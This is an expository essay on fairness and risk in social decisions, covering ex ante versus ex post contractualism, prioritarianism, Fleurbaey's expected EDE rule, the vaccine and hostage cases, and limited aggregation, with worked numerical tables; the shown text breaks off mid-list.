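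They chose children so that nobody could say Teresa must respect the boys' own wishes. They doubt the case would be different with adults, because deferring to a badly informed preference may do little for a person's autonomy. Teresa also owns the medicine, so she doesn't interfere with anyone's rights by choosing how to use it.

### Whose ignorance is it?

The philosopher Johann Frick, who wrote a reply to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, defends ex ante contractualism. Under this view, according to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, we should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, and a person's claim depends on a policy's expected value to them before the outcome is known. In the ten-person lottery, each person's expected wellbeing rises by 17.2, so all ten have a claim in favour of the plan and none has a claim against it. The planner knows that some will lose, but can truthfully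 tell each of the ten that the plan was the best available choice for them given what anyone knew.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this justification is weak when the planner already knows that better-informed people would reject it. Frick thinks the planner must justify the decision to Person 4, who had a good chance, whereas Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the planner must justify it to whoever turns out to have lost, and nine people are certain to lose.

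The kind of uncertainty the planner faces may also matter. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that we discount a person's complaint for objective risk, but not for ignorance. If a machine has already drawn the winning number and the planner hasn't looked, nine people have already lost, whereas if the draw is still to come and is truly random, nobody has lost yet. Fleurbaey concedes that someone who believes in an indeterministic world would not call the second case ignorance, but he thinks most practical risks are of the first kind. Breast cancer fits his description fairly well, since a woman whose test would reveal a tumour already has it.

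The full-information argument doesn't apply to the shared-fate version, because the planner doesn't even know the pattern of results. A fully informed planner would accept the plan in the good state and refuse it in the bad one, so a planner who doesn't know the state can't infer which choice an informed one would make. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that the same is true whenever only one person's interests are at stake.

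Many real risks lie between the lottery and the shared-fate version. Suppose each of the ten people has an independent 10% chance of ending at 200. With an ε of 2, the planner would welcome the result if at least three people won, which has a probability of about 7%, and regret it otherwise. Although the planner would very likely regret the result, the Principle of Full Information again gives no answer, because it applies only when the verdict is certain. A planner who wants an answer in such cases needs a complete rule.

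The Task Force could predict the pattern more easily, because among millions of women, roughly the same number will develop cancer whichever women they are. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think a doctor acts for the patient and so shouldn't recommend screening that is bad for her in expectation. But they think public officials also have a duty of fairness. Officials might take money from services that help every woman a little and spend it on reducing false alarms until screening was worthwhile for each patient. That could be the better policy even if it lowered every woman's expected wellbeing compared with no screening.

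### Priority for people's results

The simplest complete rule is expected prioritarianism. The planner applies the priority function φ to each person's final wellbeing, adds up, and takes the expected value. With ε = 2, φ(w) is −1/w. In the named-winner and lottery versions, the average of φ is the same in every state:

(1/10) × (−1/200) + (9/10) × (−1/8) = −0.113.

In the shared-fate version, the average is −1/200 in the good state, which has a one in ten chance, and −1/8 in the bad state, which has a nine in ten chance. The expected value is again −0.113, the same as if everyone were certain to have 8.85. Without the plan everyone has 10, so the planner rejects all three versions.

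The rule gives every version the same value because it adds up φ over all the entries in the table, and in each version a tenth of the probability falls on 200 and the rest on 8. The total is the same whether the 200 and the 8 belong to different people in the same state or to the same person in different states.

This is awkward in the shared-fate version, where no inequality can arise. The planner refuses the plan on everyone's behalf, although it would raise each person's expected wellbeing from 10 to 27.2. Fleurbaey doubts that concern about inequality can justify overruling people when no inequality will result.

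Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve based a well-known objection on this problem in 2009. In *Prioritarianism*, Agmon and Hitchens (2019) explain the objection with the example of a stranger who must send children to live in the city or the country. A disabled child does better in the city, near medical support, while an able-bodied child does better in the country.

| | Disabled | Able-bodied | Average |
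|---|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Country | 20 | 90 | 55 |

In one case, two siblings, one disabled and one able-bodied, must live together. In the other, there is only one child, who has an even chance of turning out to be disabled. At ε = 2, expected prioritarianism assigns about 44.4 to the city and 32.7 to the country in both cases, so the stranger should choose the city each time, for equally strong reasons.

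Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the reasons differ. If the single child moves to the country and turns out to be disabled, the stranger can say, "I did what was best for you, given what I knew." The stranger can't say this to the disabled sibling, and would have to say that the move was meant to help someone who was already better off. The argument for the country should therefore be stronger for the single child, even if the city is the right choice in both cases.

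Prioritarians can reply that they also value autonomy. A stranger who does what the single child would want for herself respects her autonomy, whereas two siblings with opposed interests have no single wish for the stranger to respect. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to block this reply by making the child too young to have relevant preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that we then have no information about what the child values. We can assign values to her possible lives only if some things are good for people whatever they want, and we also need to assume that only a narrow range of attitudes to risk is rational. Many prioritarians reject one or both assumptions, so they needn't accept the example.

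This reply may help prioritarians with the case of the child, but it helps them less with the ten people. If the planner should accept the shared-fate plan because all ten want it, the same reason supports the lottery, which all ten want just as much. To accept the plan but reject the lottery, a prioritarian would have to appeal to the lottery's inequality, and prioritarians say that inequality doesn't matter in itself. Some philosophers deny that there is any difference to explain. McCarthy, for example, rejects prioritarianism because of how it treats one-person cases, but concludes that we should be utilitarians and treat the child and the siblings alike.

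### The expected EDE rule

Fleurbaey proposes a different order of steps. The planner first works out the EDE of the outcome in each state, then takes the expected value of those EDEs. A single child's EDE is that child's wellbeing, so the rule favours the country, where the expected value is 55, over the city, where it is 45. For the siblings, the rule favours the city, where the EDE is 44.4, over the country, where it is 32.7.

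In the lottery, the EDE is 8.85 whoever wins, so the expected EDE is also 8.85. Under shared fate, the outcomes are equal, so the expected EDE is each person's expected wellbeing, 27.2. Without the plan, each of the three inequality-averse rules gives 10. With the plan and ε = 2, they compare as follows.

| Version | Ex ante egalitarianism | Expected prioritarianism | Expected EDE rule |
|---|---|---|---|
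| Named winner | 8.85 | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| Lottery | 27.2 | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| Shared fate | 27.2 | 8.85 | 27.2 |

The expected EDE rule is the only one of the three under which the planner accepts shared fate and refuses the lottery. If the ten people have separate 10% chances, the expected EDE is about 8.95, so the planner refuses that too.

Fleurbaey, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2010, derives the rule from three premises:

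- Dominance: an option is better if it has the better outcome in every state.
- Unanimity without risk: if there is no uncertainty and everyone is better off under one option, it is better.
- Unanimity about equal risks: if, under both options, everyone is sure to share the same fate, the option with the higher expected wellbeing is better.

He proves that a planner who accepts all three must prefer whichever option has the higher expected EDE. The proof replaces a complicated prospect with a simpler one that is equally good:

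1. Take the outcome in one state. By the second premise, giving everyone a very high level would be better than this outcome, and giving everyone a very low level would be worse. Somewhere between them is the level at which the comparison switches, and this is the outcome's EDE.
2. Replace the outcome in each state with one in which everyone has its EDE. By dominance, the prospect as a whole becomes neither better nor worse.
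3. Everyone now shares the same fate in every state, so the third premise applies. The planner must rank such prospects by expected wellbeing, which is now the expected EDE.

For the lottery, the second step puts everyone at 8.85 in all ten states, which is clearly worse than 10. The shared-fate version needs no replacement. (A planner whose rankings jump abruptly may have outcomes that are not exactly as good as any equal one. Fleurbaey allows for this by using levels just above and just below the switching point, and the result then leaves some ties undecided.)

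The premises leave open how averse to inequality the planner should be. A utilitarian, whose EDE is the average, satisfies all three, and so does a planner who uses rank-based weights or any value of ε. Fleurbaey's result therefore concerns how to combine a view about inequality with risk, and someone who wants the lottery rejected must still defend their view about inequality separately.

The third premise is the most open to challenge because it assumes that expected wellbeing correctly measures people's chances. People with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² value the shared-fate plan at 9.92, so they would all refuse it. The premise would then have to refer to their own valuations.

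### Is it better to lose together?

The expected EDE rule implies a preference among risks that threaten each individual equally. Suppose a hazard gives each of two people a 50% chance of an early death, which would reduce their lifetime wellbeing from 10 to 2. Each has an expected wellbeing of 6. With ε = 2:

| How the deaths are linked | Expected EDE |
|---|---|
| Exactly one person dies | 3.33 |
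| The two risks are independent | 4.67 |
| Both die or neither does | 6 |

Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a planner who could remove only one of these hazards should remove the one that is certain to kill somebody. He objects to ex ante egalitarianism and expected prioritarianism because they imply that all three are equally bad. He admits that preferring the hazard that kills either everybody or nobody is less intuitive.

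Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, give a reason for the opposite preference. If Amy and Bob have opposite fates, one of them will survive any disaster, but if they share a fate, their whole society has an even chance of disappearing. Hayashi and Lombardi call the first arrangement "socially riskless" and think a planner should be free to prefer it for that reason.

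Fleurbaey replies that we fear such catastrophes mainly because they threaten later generations. If the planner's table already includes everyone the decision affects, it includes the losses to those generations, and counting the catastrophe separately would count those losses twice. This is a good reply to someone worried that the table leaves people out, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the survival of a community or a culture matters over and above the wellbeing of its members. Fleurbaey's framework, like Harsanyi's, can't take that into account.

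### Do the dead count?

Unlike the simpler rules, the expected EDE rule has the drawback that people unaffected by a decision can change the verdict on it. Fleurbaey shows this with four prospects that depend on a fair coin and give Ann and Bob an expected wellbeing of 2 each. The table uses ε = 0.5 because some wellbeing levels are zero.

| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected EDE |
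|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| They share a fate | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Only Ann takes a risk | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | 1.71 |
| They have opposite fates | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1 |

The rule is meant to give the fourth prospect a low value, because that prospect is certain to leave one person with 4 and the other with nothing. The value it gives the third is harder to defend. If Ann were alone, the rule would rate her gamble exactly as good as 2 for certain. Bob has 2 whatever she does, but with him there the rule rates her gamble worse than playing safe, because she will end up either above or below him.

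Somebody whose wellbeing is fixed in every state may also be dead. Suppose the planner in the shared-fate version counts ten ancestors who all lived at the same level. Nothing the planner does can affect them, but with ε = 2 the expected EDE of all twenty people depends on how well the ancestors lived:

| Ancestors' level | Without the plan | With the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 10 | 27.2 | accept |
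| 5 | 6.67 | 6.51 | reject |
| 10 | 10 | 9.90 | reject |
| 20 | 13.3 | 13.9 | accept |

The planner accepts the plan if the ancestors' level was above about 12.1 and rejects it otherwise. Under the expected-total rule, ex ante egalitarianism and expected prioritarianism, the ancestors add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancel out. Economists call such rules separable. Blackorby and colleagues proposed in 2005 that any acceptable rule should not depend on the utilities of the dead. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) give a practical argument for this requirement: we know little about how well people lived in the distant past.

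Fleurbaey offers several defences. He thinks it reasonable for a generation to worry about falling below its ancestors, as advocates of sustainability do. This worry applies to the third row of the table, where a loss would leave the living at 8 when their ancestors had 10, but not to the second, where even a loss would leave the living better off than their ancestors. For cases like the second, he points to the rank-based version of his rule, in which the planner works out the expected wellbeing of the worst-off position, the second worst-off and so on, then applies fixed weights. If a gamble never changes anyone's rank, this version respects people's unanimous expectations. It therefore accepts the plan when the ancestors' level was 5, because the living rank above them in both states. Fleurbaey proves that the rank-based rules are the only impartial and continuous ones that satisfy dominance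 and respect unanimity in this wider range of cases.

The planner could also count only people who are alive now or will live later. But the verdict may then depend on when the planner evaluates the decision, because people drop out of the calculation as they die. Fleurbaey calls this a deep failure of rationality, though he expects it to cause little trouble in practice, since few decisions leave everyone now alive unaffected. Leaving out the dead still means counting living people whom a decision doesn't affect.

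### A slightly stronger premise

A natural repair would be to let the affected people decide. Fleurbaey considers a premise for cases in which some people share the same risk while everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk: the result is better if the risk raises the expected wellbeing of those who take it. This seems harmless because the others are no worse off.

Together with dominance, however, the premise excludes any aversion to inequality. Take three of the options open to Ann and Bob, again with a fair coin:

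| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles | 4.01, 2 | 0.01, 2 |
| Both are safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both gamble together | 2.99, 2.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Ann's gamble has an expected value of 2.01 for her and doesn't affect Bob, so by the new premise it is better than safety. Safety is better than gambling together, which gives each of them an expected 1.99. Ann's gamble is therefore better than gambling together. But a planner with an ε of 0.5 prefers gambling together in both states, since its EDE is 2.99 against 2.92 on heads and 0.99 against 0.57 on tails. By dominance, gambling together is then better than Ann's gamble, which contradicts the earlier ranking. The same contradiction arises for a planner with a weaker aversion to inequality if we use amounts smaller than a hundredth of a unit.

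Only a weighted sum of wellbeing is consistent with the new premise. In the two-person case, if Bob's level is fixed, the premise requires the planner to rank Ann's gambles by her expected wellbeing, so the EDE must be a straight-line function of her level. The same holds for Bob's level when Ann's is fixed. The EDE could still contain a constant or a term that multiplies their levels together, but it must equal x when both have level x. This rules out both terms and leaves a weighted average of the two levels.

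This result is in some ways stronger than Harsanyi's theorem, because it needs only dominance and a narrow form of unanimity. Fleurbaey regards it as a serious challenge to his own rule and to inequality aversion in general. His main answer is that the planner learns something from Bob's presence. If Ann gambles and wins, the worst-off person is Bob at 2, and if she loses, it is Ann at almost nothing. The gamble can therefore only hurt whoever ends up worst off, which Ann has no reason to consider if she looks only at her own chances.

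He also distinguishes between regretting a risk and forbidding it. Everybody often does badly under the safe alternative, so a planner who dislikes inequality may still prefer the gamble. This is sensible advice, but the theorem still holds. Anyone who accepts both dominance and an aversion to inequality must sometimes stop people from taking a good risk that affects nobody else's wellbeing.

### Counting both chances and results

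The expected EDE rule also ignores who had a chance. It values the ten-person lottery exactly as it values the plan with a named winner. Fleurbaey himself later argued that a person's chances should count too. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, compare risks for two people, Chelsey and Dave, in two equally likely states. Here is their example with one choice of numbers:

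| | State 1 (Chelsey, Dave) | State 2 (Chelsey, Dave) | Expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Chelsey risks a loss for her own gain | 40, 60 | 90, 60 | 65, 60 |
| Chelsey risks a loss for Dave's gain | 40, 60 | 60, 90 | 50, 75 |

The second option is easier to justify to Chelsey than the third, because she might be the one who gains. But both options produce wellbeing levels of 40 and 60 in the first state and 60 and 90 in the second, so any impartial rule based only on results must rank them equally. At ε = 2, the expected EDE of all three options is exactly 60. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that a planner should care about a mixture of each person's expected and final wellbeing.

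Economists had already tried mixtures of this kind. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler, 1997) argues that a planner has to deal with inequality and uncertainty together. One of its examples averages the expected Gini index and the Gini index of people's expected incomes. We can likewise give equal weight to the EDE of people's expectations and the expected EDE of the results. For the ten-person case with ε = 2, the mixture gives 8.85 for the named winner, 18.0 for the lottery and 27.2 for shared fate. It also gives a higher value to Chelsey's risk for her own gain (61.2) than to her risk for Dave's (60).

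Many people will find this ranking of the three versions attractive, in which equal chances improve an unequal plan and equal results improve it further. The mixture also fits the behaviour of the dictators in Brock and colleagues' experiment, who seemed to care about both chances and results. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that Saito took a similar approach in 2013 to model individuals who prefer fairness.

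But a mixture has the problems of both its parts, as two earlier examples show. It violates dominance because it accepts the ten-person lottery, although every possible result is worse than 10 by the planner's own standard. It also violates unanimity because it rejects the two-region climate change, which would raise both regions' expected wellbeing from 10 to 11. Averaging 11 with the expected EDE of 3.6 gives only 7.3. Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If chances have more than about 6% of the weight, the mixture still accepts the ten-person lottery, and with less than that it rejects it although all ten people favour it. The mixture also isn't separable.

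Hayashi and Lombardi report that Gajdos and Maurin, who extended the approach in 2004, required the planner to respect unanimity only when it holds both before and after the outcome is known. The lottery doesn't meet this condition, because the ten people stop agreeing once they know who has won. *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) instead adds a term for the correlation between people's fates to a Gini measure, which allows a planner to favour both a shared destiny and fair lotteries.

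Another strategy keeps dominance by letting the value of a result depend on the chances people had, much as Broome suggested. *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) presents two formulas from work in progress. The first multiplies the EDE in each state by a factor that falls as people's expectations become more unequal. In the second, the planner averages φ with extra weight on people whose prospects were poor.

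Both formulas rank the lottery above a named winner, and both match the expected EDE rule when everyone has the same expectations. With ε = 2, they therefore still rule out the lottery, which scores 8.85. Under the second formula, the named-winner plan falls to about 8.03 if each person's weight is inversely proportional to their expected wellbeing.

The first formula can favor a plan that leaves everyone worse off. If its factor also uses a curve with an exponent of 2, the named-winner plan is worth only about 3.1, so the planner would rather have everyone at 4 than nine people at 8 and one at 200. The formula counts the inequality twice, once in the results and again in the expectations, even though nothing was uncertain. The second formula avoids this fault in the ten-person case because it always gives an average of the levels that people actually reach. Unlike the first, it can also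 justify giving more to someone who had poor prospects than to someone equally well off who had good ones.

Bardier and colleagues say that their principles of fairness don't yet narrow the possible rules to a simple family. Fleurbaey and colleagues had earlier studied what such an approach could achieve, letting the value of a person's result depend on everything that might have happened to them. They found more possible rules than before, but an inequality-averse planner still had to choose between three things they would like to avoid: violating dominance, overruling people's preferences about their own risks, and letting unaffected people change the verdict.

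## What complaint does a person have who loses for the sake of a higher average?

The rules compared so far combine everyone's wellbeing or chances into one value for the group. Contractualists ask instead whether we could justify a plan to each person separately. In the best-known version, from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject.

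As Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, people may reject a principle only because of how it affects them personally, not on behalf of a group or because the outcome is bad overall. Such a personal objection is a complaint. We compare complaints one against one, and it is unreasonable to insist on a complaint if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

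In an example of Scanlon's, an accident traps a worker, Jones, in a television transmitter room, where he suffers extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. No single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so we should free him however many people are watching. A utilitarian would have to leave him there if the audience were large enough.

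### One loser against the winner

In the named-winner version of the ten-person case, the plan leaves each of the nine losers 2 units worse off. But Person 1 also has a complaint if the planner rejects the plan, because they would stay at 10 units instead of rising to 200, missing out on 190. If we compare complaints by size alone, Person 1's is 95 times as strong as any loser's, and the planner should go ahead.

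Scanlon's ban on adding complaints together is quite different from a concern about inequality. An egalitarian can object that the plan leaves one person 192 units above everyone else, but under Scanlon's view Person 4 can object only to losing 2 units. The ban protects whoever has the most at stake, even if that person isn't badly off. If the plan took 2 units from each of a thousand people to give one person 190, the total would fall by 1,810 and a utilitarian would reject it, but the person denied the 190 would still have the strongest complaint.

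Scanlon doesn't measure complaints by wellbeing alone, and there are at least two ways to strengthen the losers' case.

We could give more weight to losses that leave people worse off by measuring each complaint as a change in φ. With ε = 2, a loser's complaint is 1/8 − 1/10 = 0.025 and the winner's is 1/10 − 1/200 = 0.095. The winner's complaint is still almost four times as strong. A prioritarian with the same ε rejects the plan only because the nine losses add up to 0.225, which is more than 0.095. A single loser's complaint would be stronger than the winner's only if ε were above about 4.1.

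We could also distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. The nine losers end up worse off than they started, while Person 1 would only miss out on a gain. If a harm counts more than 95 times as much as a missed benefit of the same size, the losers' complaints outweigh Person 1's.

| How we measure complaints | Each loser | The winner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | 2 | 190 | accept |
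| Loss weighted by φ, with ε = 2 | 0.025 | 0.095 | accept |
| Harms count 100 times as much as missed benefits | 200 | 190 | reject |

The last measure probably comes closest to what many people would say on the losers' behalf, but it depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the plan is already in force and somebody proposes to return everyone to 10. Person 1 would lose 190 and the other nine would gain only 2 each, so under this measure the planner must keep a distribution they would not have been allowed to create. Anyone who relies on the measure therefore needs to explain why the starting point deserves protection.

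### A million children and three vaccines

Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, examines contractualists' attempts to avoid adding up harms. She points out that most of our conduct only risks harming people, and that even a gun aimed at someone's head may misfire. Contractualists therefore need to say how strong a complaint about a risk is.

Ex ante contractualists base complaints on people's chances, so a 1% chance of losing 50 units grounds a complaint of half a unit. In the usual ex post version, complaints depend on the outcome, so the harm counts in full if we know that somebody will suffer it. Scanlon first took the ex post view and later moved to the ex ante one.

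The standard test cases come from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one vaccine:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The risks are independent, so about 1,000 children will die, but nobody knows which.
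- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already name because of a feature of their genes.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

| | Expected deaths | Expected total | Lowest expected wellbeing of any child | Lowest actual wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
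| Vaccine 1 | 0 | 8 million | 8 | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | 1,000 | 9.99 million | 9.99 | 0, almost certainly |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 | 9.99 million | 0 | 0 |

Under the expected-total rule, Vaccines 2 and 3 are equally good and both are better than Vaccine 1. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 because it raises every child's expected wellbeing. But he prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because each doomed child would lose 8 units under Vaccine 3, while nobody loses more than 2 under Vaccine 1. An ex post contractualist prefers Vaccine 1 to both others. On this view, it doesn't matter that the victims of Vaccine 2 can't be identified yet, since it is practically certain that some child who could have lived at 8 will die.

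Frick defends his choice by considering one child at a time. If Clara were the only patient, Vaccine 2 would be the better choice for her, and she would have no complaint if she were unlucky. Frick asks why an unlucky child should have a stronger complaint just because a million children face the same gamble. He argues that anyone who says somebody was bound to die is adding up harms across different possible worlds. Defenders of the full-information argument would answer that we already know the children who will die would object if they knew it.

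### Rules that are good for everyone in advance

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of a different kind of case. Suppose a rule selects a tiny minority at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether or not they agree. The research might benefit everybody so much that each person's prospects improve. If we discount the harm by its improbability, nobody has a complaint against the rule.

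Frick replies with a **decomposition test**, under which we must be able to justify each voluntary action a rule involves to everyone at the time somebody performs it. The random selection may pass. But the rule fails when the researchers begin an experiment, because they then know whom they are about to hurt, and that person's complaint is no longer about a small risk. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody has to do anything further to the unlucky children after the injections.

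The test distinguishes exposing people to a risk from deliberately harming a known person, as many people would want a theory to do. Its drawback is that it rules out the experiments even though they would have improved everyone's prospects, so Frick can't rely on unanimity alone.

Whether the ten-person lottery passes the test can depend on how officials run it. Suppose harms count 100 times as much as missed benefits. If officials first draw the winner and then take 2 units from each of the others, the second step fails the test, because they now know whom they are harming. If the draw itself changes everyone's wellbeing, there is no second step and the lottery passes, even though the chances and results are the same.

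Ex post contractualists face the opposite charge, that they would forbid ordinary activities such as flying and building bridges. If we allow aviation for long enough, a crash will almost certainly kill someone on the ground. That person has a more serious complaint than a traveller who objects to a ban, perhaps only because it makes a journey slower. Scanlon hoped to permit such activities as long as people took reasonable precautions. Sune Holm, whom Suikkanen cites, points out that these activities also save lives and prevent other serious harms. A ban would therefore leave somebody with an equally serious complaint.

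Holm's reply works well for air travel if flying prevents enough deaths, but less well for an activity that brings many people only pleasure or convenience. Many people would also want to compensate the victims, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers what both versions of contractualism imply about compensation.

### People with names and people without

Critics of the ex ante view also say that it favours identified victims over statistical ones. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Gareth will die unless we spend all our money on rescuing him. We could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners and save two lives on average. An ex ante contractualist rescues Gareth, because he faces certain death and no other miner can complain of more than an extra 2% risk.

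The number of other miners makes no difference to this comparison. With a million of them, the safety measures would save about 20,000 lives, and Gareth would still have the strongest complaint. Frick thinks this goes too far, and that at some point the loss of life should outweigh what contractualism requires. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much if we have to turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer, and that ex post contractualists could use the same remedy.

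Frick thinks ex post contractualists would have to let Gareth die even in the case with 100 miners, because two deaths outnumber one and Scanlon lets numbers break ties. Rüger disagrees, because two is only the expected number of deaths. He calculates about a 60% chance that at least two miners would die, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account.

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view sometimes adds up harms implicitly. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at Zeta's box, which is ordinary glass, and kill her, or at the other 25, which are thicker. The thicker glass will stop the bullets, but each hostage inside will be injured and drop from 10 to 9.5 in wellbeing. We have to choose which he does, or he will kill everyone. Zeta would lose 10 units and each of the others only half a unit, so any contractualist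 should save her.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage has a 25/26 chance of staying at a wellbeing of 10 and a 1/26 chance of dying, so each has an expected wellbeing of about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.52. All 26 hostages therefore have better prospects if he kills the person in the weak box, so an ex ante contractualist must let him.

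This result depends on the number of hostages. With 19 people behind the thick glass instead of 25, the same calculation would save the person in the weak box, although nobody's injury would be any less serious. The choice switches at 20, where the smaller injuries add up to the 10 units the victim would lose. A utilitarian would switch at the same point, because when everyone has the same prospects, each person's expected wellbeing is the expected total divided by the number of people. A planner who does what is best for each person in advance therefore also maximises the expected total.

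Frick accepts this and describes it as counting the numbers without aggregating. His description is accurate, since no hostage has to accept anything for another's benefit when the choice is made. But a contractualist who wanted to protect individuals from being outnumbered by minor complaints can no longer do so.

When people's prospects differ, the ex ante view can also protect victims less than utilitarianism does. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen discusses, a hundred labourers are about to till a field, and one of them is certain to step on a hidden mine. You could remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which would be a tenth as bad for you as the explosion would be for the victim. Because each labourer has only a 1% risk, each has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and the ex ante view allows you to leave the mine in place. Utilitarianism would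 require you to remove it.

### Which kind of uncertainty weakens a complaint?

Mahtani's example of the doctor and her two patients showed that a person's chances can depend on how we describe them. Bastian Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests which descriptions contractualists should use. He adapts a series of cases from Otsuka in which a government must protect the country from a deadly pathogen. One way of doing so will cost a man called Bob Johnson his leg. The alternative puts 40 million Californians at risk of death, and the cases differ in how:

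| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a particular genetic predisposition | 100% |
| Wheel | A truly random roulette wheel picks one person to die | 100% |
| Guns | Each person has a separate, random 1-in-40-million chance of dying | 63% |
| Gas | A random chemical reaction either kills everyone or harms nobody | 1 in 40 million |

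The expected number of deaths is one in every case. Each Californian, identified by name, has a one in 40 million risk of dying. Frick would therefore allow the government to choose California in every case, at least if finding the person with the genetic predisposition would be impossible or too costly.

Steuwer distinguishes Dust from the others because "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever happens next, and that person will certainly die if the government releases the dust. We should count their complaint in full, even though we don't know their name. In Wheel, "the person who will die" doesn't yet refer to anybody in particular, so everyone has only a tiny complaint and the government may spin the wheel. Steuwer thinks a justification must address a particular person, though the speaker need not know who it is.

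This version avoids Rüger's conclusion about the opaque boxes, because "the person in the weak box" already refers to someone. But it depends on a moral difference between ignorance and objective chance, and Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist. If they don't, the victims of Vaccine 2 are doomed before we inject them, and Steuwer's view would forbid that vaccine just as the ex post view does.

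Steuwer also uses Gas to raise a problem for ex post contractualists. When a death isn't certain, they have to discount the complaint of whoever would be worst off. The discounted complaint is strong in Guns and almost nothing in Gas, so they would treat the two cases differently even though the expected loss is the same. To treat them alike, they would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints, which Scanlon refused to do for the television viewers.

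Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, replies that ex post contractualists shouldn't try to treat such cases alike. Suppose you must either aim a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a person and pull the trigger, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because we owe justification only to people who exist, and there may be nobody in the box.

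This gives a reason to favour known victims that doesn't depend on objective chance. But Zameska admits that the view seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people, which would raise the expected number of deaths from 0.17 to about 17. Zameska considers this a general problem with refusing to aggregate, but a planner would still need to solve it before using the theory.

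### Living under a risk as a complaint

Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view while allowing Vaccine 2. If someone plays Russian roulette with you and the gun doesn't fire, you can still complain about the danger. Suikkanen therefore counts both the harm a person actually suffers and the risk they had to live with. A person may add up their own complaints but not combine them with other people's.

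Under Vaccine 1, a child can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced a 100% risk of it. Under Vaccine 2, a dying child can complain about death and about having faced a 0.1% risk of it. On Rüger's scale, the actual losses are 2 and 8, and the risks, measured by expected loss from full health, are 2 and 0.01. If we multiply the risk part by slightly more than three, Vaccine 2 is the better choice because the complaint against Vaccine 1 is larger (2 + 3.1 × 2 = 8.2, compared with 8 + 3.1 × 0.01 ≈ 8.03).

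The result here depends entirely on the multiplier, and nothing in the theory fixes its value. Suikkanen points out that for any opinion about when to help a larger group, some version of the view will match it, and he regards this as an answer to its critics. This flexibility is also a weakness, much like the one in Broome's proposal to count unfairness as a harm. Unless we settle how much a risk matters before we look at the cases, we can't use the view to decide which vaccine to choose.

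### When may complaints add up?

Even without risk, strict one-against-one comparison has consequences that many people reject. If we can save one person from death or a hundred people from paralysis, the person facing death has the strongest complaint, so on this view we must let the hundred become paralysed.

**Limited aggregation** is a compromise that lets us add up weaker complaints against a stronger one only if they are strong enough to be relevant to it. Enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve bases relevance on what we can ask one person to bear for another. Paralysis is relevant to death because you needn't accept it to save a stranger's life, whereas a headache isn't relevant because you would have to accept one.

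In the ten-person case, few people would think Person 4 must give up a fifth of their wellbeing for a stranger's gain, so the nine losses are probably relevant. By size alone, the losses add up to only 18 against a gain of 190, and the plan goes ahead. But if we weight both sides by φ with ε = 2, the losses add up to 0.225 against a gain of 0.095, and the plan fails. Defending the losers in this way therefore requires both giving priority to the worse off and, to some extent, adding up losses across people.

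Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no adequate view of this kind is possible. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out the argument in three cases:

1. You can cure one person's headache, but this creates a minute risk that somebody else will die. You should cure it, just as you may drive to a shop to buy someone aspirin.
2. You can cure an enormous number of headaches, but one person will certainly die. You should not.
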